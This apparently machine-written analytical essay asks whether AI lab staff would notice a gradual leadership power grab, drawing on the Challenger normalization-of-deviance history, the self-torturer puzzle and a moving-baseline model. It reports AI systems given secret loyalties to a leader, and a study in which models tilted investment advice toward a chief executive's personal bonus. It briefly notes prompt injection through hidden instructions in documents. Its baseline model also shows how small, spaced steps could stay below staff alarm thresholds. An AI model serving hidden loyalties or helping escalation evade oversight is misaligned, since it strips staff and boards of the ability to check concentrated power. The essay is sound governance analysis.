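# Normalization of Deviance, Gradual Escalation and Whether AI Lab Staff Would Recognize a Power Grab

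## How a leadership power grab could depend on staff who do not notice it

A frontier AI developer, or AI lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training such a model takes data centres full of specialised chips, as well as people to design the training process, prepare the data, write the code, test the result and guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model). The model has to pass a safety review, which involves testing and approval, before the lab uses or releases it. Labs also use models inside the company, which is known as internal deployment, often months before the public can use them and sometimes with no public release at all.

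A leadership power grab would be an attempt by the people who run an AI company to gain illegitimate control over the company, a state or society, outside the checks that bind them, such as the board, courts, regulators and elected government. It would not necessarily be illegal, since a chief executive who secretly trained the company's models to serve his own interests might break no law. A company that grew very rich by selling good products would hold a great deal of power, but it would not have gained that power through a power grab.

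Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in an essay reported by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that AI companies are "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. The companies control large data centres and know best how to use the models, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users.

The fullest account of the threat is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. It argues that AI systems better than top human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design could let one person or a very small group seize a state, even an established democracy. It makes no claim about how many leaders would want to do so. According to the report, the most plausible power-seeker begins with much more moderate aims. Early on, staff would therefore have no takeover plan to notice,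 and a leader asked about one could honestly deny it.

Nobody has a good estimate of how likely this is. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario from October 2025, puts the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming AI systems do not themselves take over. These figures are the team's guesses.

### Why leaders have needed their staff

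Rulers and executives have always had to work through other people. Davidson and colleagues call human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders "a crucial check on power", and they point to soldiers who refuse to join coups, to corporate whistleblowers, and to the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. (The next official in line did fire him. Refusal made the order costly without preventing it.)

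AI labs have depended on their staff more than most companies do because so few people can do the work. *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's commentary published by Brookings in early 2025, cites one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The number had since grown, but standout researchers were still receiving packages of $5 million or more a year. Employees had used this leverage to push back against military contracts, ask the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their own company, and demand whistleblower protection. *Machine Organizations*, an essay on companies run by AI systems, says employees hold the vast majority of the power in OpenAI because they can decide to stop working.

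That claim is probably too strong. Brookings concedes that there may be no employee who could single-handedly stop the release of a dangerous model, that leaders control the budgets, and that when people resign in protest others take their place. Its most striking case of staff power also weakens the claim, because the employees used their leverage to restore a leader against the body whose job was to oversee him. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the workforce threatened to leave unless he came back, which he did within days.

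A leader who wanted to misuse a model would have to get past many people. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration*, a 2026 essay, estimates that perhaps dozens or hundreds of people have reasonable oversight of each major release, and that several look at any given small change.

### How automation could shrink that need

The Forethought report's main warning is that advanced AI could end this dependence, and it describes three ways this could happen. An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one person or a small group, which the report calls singular loyalties. AI systems could have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. A few people could also gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems, because a chief executive can demand unrestricted use on grounds of productivity, and because the researchers who now need those systems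 for their work would have lost their jobs.

In one of the report's illustrations, a lab builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want further ethical constraints, but management argues that these would hurt productivity, and wins. This is a routine disagreement for an engineering company, and nothing scandalous has happened. But the lab now has an AI workforce that will carry out unethical but lawful instructions, including an instruction to give the next generation of models a hidden loyalty.

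Part of this is already happening. Axios reported in January 2026 that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own models, and Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at the major AI companies. But the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much a lab depends on its staff. A lab whose engineers write almost no code may still need them to choose what to build, judge whether it works and approve its use, and each of them can refuse.

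It is unclear whether AI staff would refuse to help with a power grab. Discussing armies in the same essay, Amodei expects trained humans to be more likely than machines to object to illegal orders. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) provides some experimental evidence from an office setting. Eight frontier models made investment recommendations for a fictional company over 5,757 trials. The investments cost money at once and paid off later, and the models could see a document tying the chief executive's bonus to an operating-income target. The researchers varied whether the company was on course to hit that target. They found that the models acted to benefit the chief executive personally, and a placebo test was evidence against the explanation that the models were only looking after the company. Biased investment advice is much less serious than helping with a coup, but the result is relevant because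 models from different laboratories showed this bias when they reported to an executive, without the executive having to build it in.

Executives also have an advantage over other insiders because, as *AI Integrity* (2026) notes, they can often override the security controls that apply to everyone else.

Automation may not fully remove staff's leverage over a lab's leaders. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* gives several reasons, which count against its own thesis. Automation sometimes makes each worker more productive and so more worth hiring, at least for a while. A lab could use its surplus AI labour for auditing and scrutiny, and could involve more people in oversight. Leaders might hold back for fear that someone else would seize the concentrated control they had created. The author finds the outlook unclear, which seems right.

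### Losing influence with nobody seizing it

A lab might let its researchers go simply to save money. Human experts are expensive and may slow down work that machines do better, and a company that keeps them on principle could lose to one that does not. This would resemble gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence to AI systems without anyone taking it from them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without human participation. As AI systems become more competitive than people, decision-makers at every level face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist lose their places to those who do not. The process needs no "coordinated power-seeking". In the extreme case, executives would lose power too, because they would be delegating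 to systems they no longer understand well enough to steer.

The two accounts also differ on what noticing would achieve. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would see what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily", mostly because coordination would be difficult. Economic pressure spills over into politics and culture, so while a society tries to defend human influence in one area, its means of defence weaken in the others. People could understand the process and still fail to stop it. A power grab, by contrast, is led by someone who needs particular people to cooperate, so a modest number of employees who understood what they were helping with could, in principle, stop it.

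Lab staff may find it hard to tell a power grab from ordinary automation, because a memo announcing that AI systems will take over a team's work could be part of either.

### Recognition and resistance

To stop a power grab deliberately, staff must recognize it, which means judging that a series of steps amounts to something illegitimate. They must then resist it by refusing, objecting, reporting or resigning. Staff might be willing to resist but fail to recognize the power grab, or they might recognize it and still not resist.

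The AI Futures Project's scenario contains an example of each failure. Its fictional chief executive asks a few employees for some extra access to company systems, giving an ordinary-sounding security reason, and they grant it. Courage does not help them, because they see no reason to refuse. In a variant described in the afterword, some employees notice that the company is shaping its model to be loyal to the chief executive, but they let it pass because they are loyal to him themselves or feel powerless to intervene.

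Whether staff help or block a power grab does not always depend on whether they recognize it. The scenario describes the employees who granted access as submissive, so they might have complied even if they had understood the full situation. An engineer can also block a step without suspecting anything, by turning down a request because the rules require a second signature.

Employees who are afraid to report a power grab need different remedies from employees who do not notice it. Davidson and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers, which helps people who already understand what is happening but not a team that sees one harmless fragment of a plan. They also recommend telling more employees how the company is using its models, which helps that team but does not make anyone less afraid to report.

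### The argument in four premises

The claim that staff would fail to stop a gradual power grab can be set out as follows.

1. Leaders can divide a power grab into small steps.
2. Staff judge each step against recent practice.
3. So no step looks alarming.
4. Having accepted earlier steps makes later ones harder to refuse.

The conclusion is that staff would not stop it in time.

Staff may fail to notice a gradual power grab largely because they compare each new step with recent practice. A person's baseline is the situation against which he judges a new step. Suppose an employee would object to any increase of more than five units in the chief executive's unchecked authority, and each step adds one unit. If his baseline stays where it was when he joined, he objects at the sixth step. If it moves up after every step, he only ever sees an increase of one unit and never objects, however large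 the total becomes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger is the best-known study of an organisation whose idea of what was acceptable shifted in roughly this way.

The argument depends on keeping every step small, but some steps may be impossible to divide. A breakpoint, meaning a step different enough in kind from the last, would give people a reason to stop whatever their baseline. The arithmetic also treats the staff as a single observer. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of seeing through the sequence, the chance that at least one would do so is about 95%. With 20 people, it is about 18%. Real employees are not independent, since they share the same information and much the same baseline, and the workforce may not act even if one person sees the pattern. Still, the figures help show why the number of humans in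 the process matters so much.

The claim about earlier acceptance applies to employees who do recognise the pattern, but only after they have approved a dozen steps that led to it. If they object now, they have to admit that their earlier approvals were mistakes and explain why this step is intolerable when the last one, barely different, was fine. The usual evidence that such a sequence can lead people to much more serious acts than the first is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers gave what they believed were electric shocks of slowly rising voltage. However, the premise is only that refusal becomes harder, and the conclusion requires it to become so hard that too few people refuse.

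Leaders would have to keep staff from recognizing a power grab only until AI systems could do the staff's work. Replacing researchers with AI systems is therefore one of the small steps toward a power grab. Each replacement is easy to defend on grounds of cost, and it leaves fewer people who could object to the next.

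## Normalization of deviance and the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Both organisations had known for more than four years that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in these joints. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan argued that they kept flying because of the normalization of deviance, the process by which an organisation comes to treat departures from its own standard as acceptable.

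By "deviance," Vaughan meant that the seals deviated from what engineers had predicted, not that somebody broke a rule. She explained in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), a summary of her research for wildland firefighters, that the engineers and managers first read the damage as a sign of danger and then, after considering it, reinterpreted it as acceptable.

### How NASA accepted damaged seals

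Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments (a "field joint"), and putty was supposed to keep the hot gas away from the rings. The original standard allowed no gas to touch them.

Vaughan divides normalization into five steps. A signal of danger appears, officials acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. If the shuttle comes back safely, the damage officials accepted becomes part of the standard for the next review.

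Shuttle mission 41-B, in February 1984, shows the whole cycle. According to the June 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the shuttle returned with charred primary O-rings in two joints. Thiokol filed a problem report, and its engineers then calculated that a jet of gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring. They found in a laboratory test that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. On 30 March senior NASA officials approved the next mission, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". It flew a week later and came back with more damage. The standard had gone from no damage to damage of up to 0.090 inches, with a margin of about 5%.

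Engineers can reasonably revise a standard in light of experience, and they learn about a new machine by doing so. NASA went wrong because each review started from the result of the last one, and nobody went back to the original standard. According to Vaughan, each decision looked correct and unremarkable on its own, and the people making them did not see where those decisions were leading.

### The O-ring record from 1977 to 1985

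The first objections to the joint design came before any shuttle had flown. In 1977 Thiokol pressurised a motor case with water. The designers had expected the joint to close under pressure, but it opened by up to 0.052 inches. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign, the first of which warned of "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either. Thiokol did not think the opening would cause significant problems, and the design stayed the same.

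In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

The flights that mattered most were these:

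| Launch | Joint temperature | Damage | What NASA and Thiokol concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 (STS-2) | 70°F | First erosion in flight, 0.053 inches deep | Thiokol blamed holes in the putty. Nobody raised the damage at the next mission's flight review. |
| February 1984 (41-B) | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Acceptable, because it was below the calculated maximum |
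| January 1985 (51-C) | 53°F | Hot gas past primary rings in both boosters; first heat damage to a backup ring | Cold had made leaks more likely, but the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 (51-B) | 75°F | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; its backup eroded too | A weak leak test had missed a bad seal. A stronger test would prevent a repeat. |
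| January 1986 (51-L, Challenger) | 31°F | A field joint failed | |

The damage became more frequent and changed in kind, but it did not simply get deeper from flight to flight. The deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in a field joint was on STS-2. Only one of the first nine flights damaged a field-joint ring, but after NASA raised the pressure of its leak test in early 1984, more than half the missions did. The test blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. NASA and Thiokol knew this and accepted it because the test also confirmed that the rings were in position.

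After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly inspected the hardware and was alarmed to find the grease between the rings blackened "just like coal". Thiokol then compressed O-rings on a test bench and measured how fast they sprang back. At 100°F a ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

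The 51-B damage, which Thiokol discovered in June 1985, looks like a breakpoint. It was nearly twice the supposed maximum, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, called it "a new and significant event" that his team did not understand. Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each of the next six flights and again for Challenger. He told the Commission that a constraint meant checking whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". The people in charge had noticed that this damage was different in kind, but within weeks they were handling it as a routine part of launch review.

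On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering that flying without fear of failure had been a "mistakenly accepted position", and that the company could lose a flight. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" Ebeling thought Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. When a commissioner asked whether he had said so, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." In December another Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, recommended that NASA close the problem in its tracking system although the redesign was unfinished, and explained that he had been asked to do so.

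### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Boisjoly recalls in *Telecon Meeting* that the overnight forecast for the launch was 18°F, and that he and his colleagues spent the day trying to persuade Thiokol's engineering managers not to launch below 53°F. That evening, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the launch by telephone for two hours. According to Vaughan, engineers had never before recommended against a launch on its eve.

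The engineers' case was weak by NASA's usual standards. They had prepared their charts in a hurry and had not reviewed them together. The charts included data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F, and other data showing damage at 75°F. Some of the charts came from earlier presentations in which Thiokol had used the same figures to recommend launching. Marshall's managers attacked the argument angrily. Thiokol then left the call for a private discussion, in which four of its managers reversed the recommendation against launching. When Marshall asked whether anyone had more to say, nobody spoke. People at the other two sites did not know that the engineers still objected. The engineers did not know that their listeners had expected a cancellation, or that Marshall's top decision-maker had been listing the people to call to stop the launch.

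The managers could have done a better analysis by including the undamaged flights. They looked only at flights with damage, which had occurred across the whole range from 53°F to 75°F. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. These counts match damage to field joints only. Nozzle joints had also been damaged on many warm flights, which may help explain why nobody had seen the pattern.

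### The three parts of the theory

Vaughan, in *System Effects*, a later chapter comparing Challenger with the loss of the shuttle Columbia, attributes both accidents to three things working together.

The work group (the engineers and managers who assessed the boosters) came to share a belief that the joint was safe. The shuttle was experimental and came back from every mission with something wrong, so a problem was not alarming in itself. Bad news was often followed by a clean flight, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. The work group thought the cold of January 1985 was a rare event that would not happen again. By mid-1985 erosion was occurring on every flight, and because the engineers had predicted it, they took it as proof that they understood the joint.

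The culture of production made this belief easier to keep. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a vehicle that would largely pay for itself, so continued funding depended on keeping to the schedule, and the engineers knew this without being told. NASA stopped flights for dangers it considered clear, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for a long study of a problem that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. Its technical culture also required engineers to support their arguments with data. That rule was sound for arguments that a launch was safe, but it worked badly on 27 January, when engineers with good reason to worry had too little data to prove that the launch was dangerous.

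Structural secrecy kept people outside the work group from correcting it. Vaughan uses this term for the way division of labour and hierarchy keep information from people who could interpret it, without anyone hiding it. Every launch went through a four-level review, but the upper levels depended on the booster team for their evidence. In February 1985 an 18-page briefing on the seals had shrunk to a one-page chart by the time it reached the top level, and the Commission found no mention of temperature in that final review. NASA's chief engineer said he would have insisted on a design change if he had known in 1982 that the joint had no reliable backup.

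### Vaughan's case against the "amoral calculator"

Many people drew a simpler conclusion from the Commission's report, that managers knew the launch was dangerous and went ahead to protect the schedule. Scholars call this the amoral calculator model, in which decision-makers break a safety rule when they calculate that they will gain more than they lose. Vaughan expected to find this too. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, an interview for the fortieth anniversary, that she chose NASA because it looked like a typical case of misconduct.

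Vaughan changed her mind after reading the archives. The engineers who protested the night before the launch had repeatedly recommended launching earlier flights with the same joint. If the managers had thought a morning launch was unsafe, they could have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters expected temperatures between 40°F and 50°F. Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake made by people who believed it was safe, and that managers had followed every NASA rule for launch decisions.

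Vaughan's claim about the rules is probably too strong. The Commission found that Marshall never told the next level of management about the 1985 launch constraint, although NASA's reporting rules required it. In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly calls Thiokol's private discussion the night before the launch unethical. Vaughan's theory explains the years of acceptance better than that night, when several engineers had recognised the danger and said so, but managers with more authority overruled them. The theory does help explain why the managers found the objection so unconvincing.

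### What the Columbia accident added

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA had downgraded the problem months before the accident. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager held up a similar piece of foam and told reporters, "We were comfortable with it."

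The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same three causes that Vaughan had described. She worked on the board's staff, so its finding was not fully independent support, but a second accident at NASA 17 years later is still substantial evidence.

The investigation also showed that NASA's earlier reforms had achieved little. After Challenger, NASA replaced or moved the managers responsible, improved its records of anomalies and brought astronauts into launch decisions. It also created a safety office, but without the direct authority over safety work that the Commission had asked for, and local safety offices were still funded by the programmes they checked. Vaughan adds that the Commission's diagnosis left out the White House and Congress, whose budgets had created much of the pressure.

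### Other theories of drift

Several other concepts closely resemble Vaughan's. One is "practical drift," which Scott Snook, a US Army officer, described in his study of the 1994 incident in which American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over Iraq. In practical drift, what each unit does slowly departs from the written procedures, and no one notices until units that have drifted apart have to work together. This differs from what happened at NASA, where the official standard itself changed.

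Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described how people looking for cheaper and easier ways to work move toward the boundary of safe operation without being able to see where it is. His model is about the pressures on behaviour and does not require an official decision to accept a risk. Sidney Dekker's "drift into failure", the broadest of these ideas and the hardest to test, covers whole organisations under long competitive pressure, in which each small adaptation makes the next easier to justify.

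### Objections to the theory

Researchers nearly always study normalization after a disaster, which makes it hard to know how often the process is harmful. NASA accepted a great many anomalies in the shuttle's early years, and most of them did not lead to disaster. A fair test would include all of them and compare how NASA handled the dangerous ones with how it handled the harmless ones. If it handled both the same way, normalization describes how NASA dealt with problems in general and does not predict which would end in disaster.

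Hindsight causes a related problem. Anyone who knows how Challenger ended can pick the O-ring memos out of thousands of other documents and see a clear warning. Vaughan criticizes the Commission for this error, and she tried to avoid it by reconstructing events in order, as insiders saw them. But she too chose to follow the O-ring decisions because she knew they had led to the disaster.

Some engineers did see the danger, Ray in 1977 and Boisjoly in 1985. Challenger therefore contradicts a strong version of the theory, in which people inside an organisation cannot see the danger. Vaughan replies that not all the engineers opposed the launch, and that all but two agreed the analysis presented that night was flawed. The case still fits a weaker version, in which enough people accept the danger that those who don't cannot stop the launch.

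The wider research literature is thin. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) searched four databases and found 33 suitable works on high-risk industries, including healthcare, oil and gas, rail and firefighting. Examples include clinicians who disconnect monitors early to speed up the operating room, and firefighters who skip safety checks before entering a damaged building. Common themes were production pressure, culture and a lack of bad consequences. But 21 of the works used secondary data, and many of the rest were case studies. One researcher coded the texts, and nobody has tested the resulting model.

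The reviewers included only works that already discussed normalization of deviance or of risk, so it isn't surprising that they found it in every industry. The meaning of the term has also shifted. Sedlar and colleagues define it as growing used to risk after repeatedly departing from standard procedures. That definition fits the clinicians well but fits Vaughan's engineers poorly, because they followed the rules.

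### Applying the idea to AI companies

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, make the most developed attempt to apply the theory to AI labs. They compare Challenger with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and find four mechanisms that they think are also at work in AI:

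- **Production pressure.** Labs compete with one another, and the United States competes with China, so people who want to delay a release have to prove that it is dangerous.
- **False assurance from prior success.** When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, the lab takes this as evidence that both the model and the tests are good.
- **Structural secrecy.** Safety teams, product teams and leaders work with different information, and the people who find a problem may lack the authority to act on it.
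- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Labs write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees did certification work on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

The paper shows that the conditions for normalization exist at AI labs but, as Barkett and colleagues accept, not that normalization is happening. Safety researchers have left labs in protest and labs have rewritten their safety policies, but this would also fit companies that were learning from experience. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether policies change after new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or after competitors' moves, which would suggest normalization. Nobody has yet run this test. They also rely on the 33-study review as evidence that these dynamics belong to high-risk organisations in general, which is more than the review can support. Their remedies, such as safety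 teams with the power to halt a release, depend on the diagnosis being right.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger uses the term more narrowly. In an essay quoted in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), he argues that companies have begun to treat the output of language models as reliable when it is not. A model may fail to follow its instructions, or an attacker may hide new instructions in a document it reads. Companies nevertheless let models take consequential actions, and some stop checking because "it worked last time". NASA similarly gained confidence after each safe return, but it held a formal review and did calculations before it accepted more damage. The companies Rehberger describes may have stopped checking without any such review.

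### What the theory lacks for a power grab

Barkett and colleagues, like Rehberger, write about accidents, which nobody at the company wants. NASA's managers gained nothing from the loss of Challenger. A leader who took illegitimate power would be getting something he wanted, and he might choose the steps and control what staff knew about them. Vaughan's theory does not cover this kind of deliberate escalation. If the leader had no plan at first, which is likely according to the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, the early steps could still be drift in Vaughan's sense.

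The theory also needs a standard to depart from. NASA's engineers had predicted no erosion and could measure the 0.053 inches that occurred. An executive's authority is much harder to measure. Suppose a lab's rules once required three people to approve a change to a model's training objectives, and now require one. An employee who has the old rule can see exactly how far the lab has moved. If nobody wrote the rule down, employees may have only a vague feeling that things used to be different, which is even weaker evidence than Boisjoly had.

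A shuttle that returned intact provided some evidence about its seals, even if NASA made too much of it. Six months without incident after a chief executive gains sole control of a lab's best model would be weaker evidence that the arrangement is safe, because an executive who meant to misuse the model would have reason to wait until he could succeed.

Finally, the people who normalized the damage at NASA had the job of reviewing it, and their official decisions left a record that Vaughan could study. Most employees of an AI lab have no such role in deciding how much power its leaders should hold. They would have to get used to each change privately, without a review or formal acceptance, and Vaughan's evidence is of little help in judging whether people do that.

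## How moving baselines hide gradual change

The argument's second premise, that staff judge each new step against recent practice, depends on whether people privately get used to each change. We need to explain how a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable outcome, and determine whether people forget where the series began.

### The heap and the self-torturer

The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for heap, is usually credited to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and if adding a single grain can never make a heap, then a million grains are not a heap either. The paradox arises for any word without a sharp boundary, including "illegitimate". A chief executive who can spend $1 million without asking the board has not escaped its control. Raising that limit by $1,000 does not change this, and neither does the next $1,000 increase.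 But a chief executive who can spend everything the company has without asking has plainly escaped the board's control.

Most philosophers think the argument contains a mistake, though they disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes several replies. On the epistemic theory, a heap begins at an exact number of grains, but nobody can discover that number. Supervaluationists think there are many acceptable ways to make "heap" precise, and that a sentence is true only if it is true on all of them. Each way draws a line somewhere, so it is true that there is a line, although no particular line is the right one. On either view, it is false that one small step never makes the difference. An employee who cannot name the step that made an arrangement illegitimate may still be right that it is illegitimate.

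*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) applies the problem to choices instead of words. A man agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may leave the dial alone or turn it up by one for $10,000. He may never turn it down. Taking the money looks sensible every week, but at setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to have the device turned off.

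Quinn's self-torturer can try out different settings every week before he decides whether to turn the dial up, so he can always compare setting 600 with setting 0. He knows how much worse the higher settings are and still sees no good reason to refuse the next step. Lab staff who remembered every earlier change perfectly could be in the same position.

Quinn answers that the man should fix a sensible stopping point in advance, say setting 300, and keep to it unless he learns something he had not anticipated. When he reaches 300 he will prefer 301, but he knew he would when he made the plan, so that preference gives him no reason to abandon it.

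White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, grants that this may be good practical advice but denies that it solves the puzzle. Suppose the man never makes a plan, assumes he will stop in time, and ends up at 1,000. He has broken no rule about keeping to plans, yet he has clearly gone wrong. White would judge his choices by the plans that would have been reasonable at the start, whether or not he made one. This suits lab staff better than Quinn's version, because few people decide when they join a company how much unchecked power they would accept in its chief executive, but they can still ask what limit would have been sensible.

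The mistake might also lie in the whole series rather than in any single choice. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, compare the man's goal of living without serious pain to the goal of writing a book. No particular hour of work is necessary for the book, but a writer who skips every hour will not finish it. Similarly, the man may accept the money at any one setting if that is the only offer he will ever get, but he must stop somewhere in the series. If they are right, an employee who objects late does not have to show that this step is worse than the last one, only that he had to stop somewhere and that this is a reasonable place.

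The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy deny that the neighbouring settings are alike. They imagine the man trying each setting many times and describing how it feels. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. The two ends of the dial differ in this way, so some neighbouring settings must too, and at some point the extra money stops being worth the extra expected pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that this does not work for every such series. If each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, a smoker faces an identical choice every time and there is no tipping point. Arntzenius and McCarthy's argument is still useful in practice, because people can use a record to detect differences that are too small to notice on a single occasion.

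Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe an amnesiac self-torturer. He forgets the earlier settings, thinks his pain comes from an accident, and has no reason to expect another offer. He makes the same choices as Quinn's self-torturer and ends up in the same pain, but he does not seem irrational. If premise 2 is true, employees are partly in his position. They may remember what the company was like three years ago, but they no longer judge what is normal by it.

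### A model of a moving baseline

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary. Concentrated control and an employee's baseline both start at 0, and control rises by *s* with each step. After each step, the employee compares the current level of control with his baseline and becomes alarmed if the gap exceeds θ. His baseline then moves a fraction α of the way to the current level. The earlier example of an employee who objects to an increase of more than five units covered only the extremes, a fixed baseline (α = 0) and one that catches up completely after every step (α = 1).

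The first gap is *s*. Each later gap is whatever remains of the previous one plus the new step:

next gap = (1 − α) × previous gap + *s*

After *n* steps, this gives:

gap = (*s*/α) × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)

The gap grows towards *s*/α and never passes it. The employee therefore never becomes alarmed if *s* is at or below αθ, however many steps there are. With θ set at 10, four cases come out like this:

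| Step size (*s*) | Speed of baseline (α) | Gap after steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Limit of the gap (*s*/α) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 (fixed) | 4, 8, 12, 16 | None | Step 3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4, 7, 9.25, 10.9 | 16 | Step 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4, 6, 7, 7.5 | 8 | Never |
| 6 | 0.5 | 6, 9, 10.5, 11.25 | 12 | Step 3 |

In the third case, control goes from 0 to 100 in 25 steps of 4, and the employee never sees a gap as large as 8. With steps of 6, the leader would need only 17 steps, but the third would alarm the employee. The leader can avoid that alarm by taking eight more steps and making each one smaller.

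The largest step that causes no alarm depends on α. It is 5 when α is 0.5 and 2.5 when α is 0.25. A leader would not know α or θ, and both would vary between employees, so he would have to guess how small a step must be to avoid alarm.

Waiting between steps also helps the person escalating if baselines move with time. Suppose an employee's baseline moves a quarter of the way to the present level each month. Monthly steps of 4 alarm him at the fourth step, as in the table. If steps of the same size come every two months, his baseline covers about 44% of the gap between steps, and the gap levels off at a peak of about 9.1, just below the level that alarms him.

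A workforce can also become comfortable with a change that happens in one large step. With α at 0.5, a single jump from 0 to 100 causes immediate alarm. But if nobody reverses it and nothing else changes, the gap shrinks to 50, 25, 12.5 and then 6.25. The employee notices the jump and has a short time to act on it.

The model is simplified. Control of a company cannot be reduced to a single number, and staff do not see every step. They may compare the present with the company's charter or with a rival lab, as well as with last quarter. An employee may also be alarmed by a change but fail to recognize a power grab because they accept an innocent explanation.

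### What a running total would catch

Manufacturers face a similar problem with machines that slowly go out of adjustment. The classic quality-control tool, the Shewhart chart, judges each measurement on its own. Bourazas explains in a set of university lecture slides that this works well for large, sudden shifts but throws away useful information about the recent past. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the deviations from a target instead. In the one-sided version of this cumulative-sum test, an inspector updates a running total after every measurement:

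new total = old total + latest deviation − *k* (or 0, if the result is negative)

Here *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The inspector raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit.

With no change as the target, an allowance of 1 and a limit of 10, this test would add 3 to its total for each step of 4 in the model, and the total would pass the limit at the fourth step. The cumulative sum counts old steps as much as new ones, but the employee with α at 0.5 discounts the past, so the same steps never alarm him. His gap is also a sum of all the steps so far, with the latest counted in full, the one before it at half, the one before that at a quarter, and so on.

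The test can also miss gradual change, because steps no larger than *k* never add to the total. But a leader would need 100 steps of 1 to raise their control from 0 to 100 without triggering the test, compared with 20 steps of 5 to do so without the employee noticing.

Somebody also has to choose a quantity to measure, such as the number of people who must approve a change to a model's training, and set a fixed target for it. An inspector who reset the target every quarter to match the previous quarter would lose most of the benefit, much as NASA did when it made the damage from one flight the standard for the next.

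### How fast people get used to unusual weather

Nobody has measured α for the staff of an AI lab, but Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) give a good estimate for Americans and the weather in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted how many in each county and week were about the weather. They then compared these counts with how far the temperature was from its 1981–1990 average for that place and time of year, and with how often similar temperatures had occurred there in the previous 15 years.

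People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. But after about five straight years of the same unusual cold, the cold no longer drew extra comment. Unusual heat seemed to lose its novelty faster, although that estimate was less precise. The baseline that best fitted the data was based on the weather two to eight years earlier, with the most weight on years two to four.

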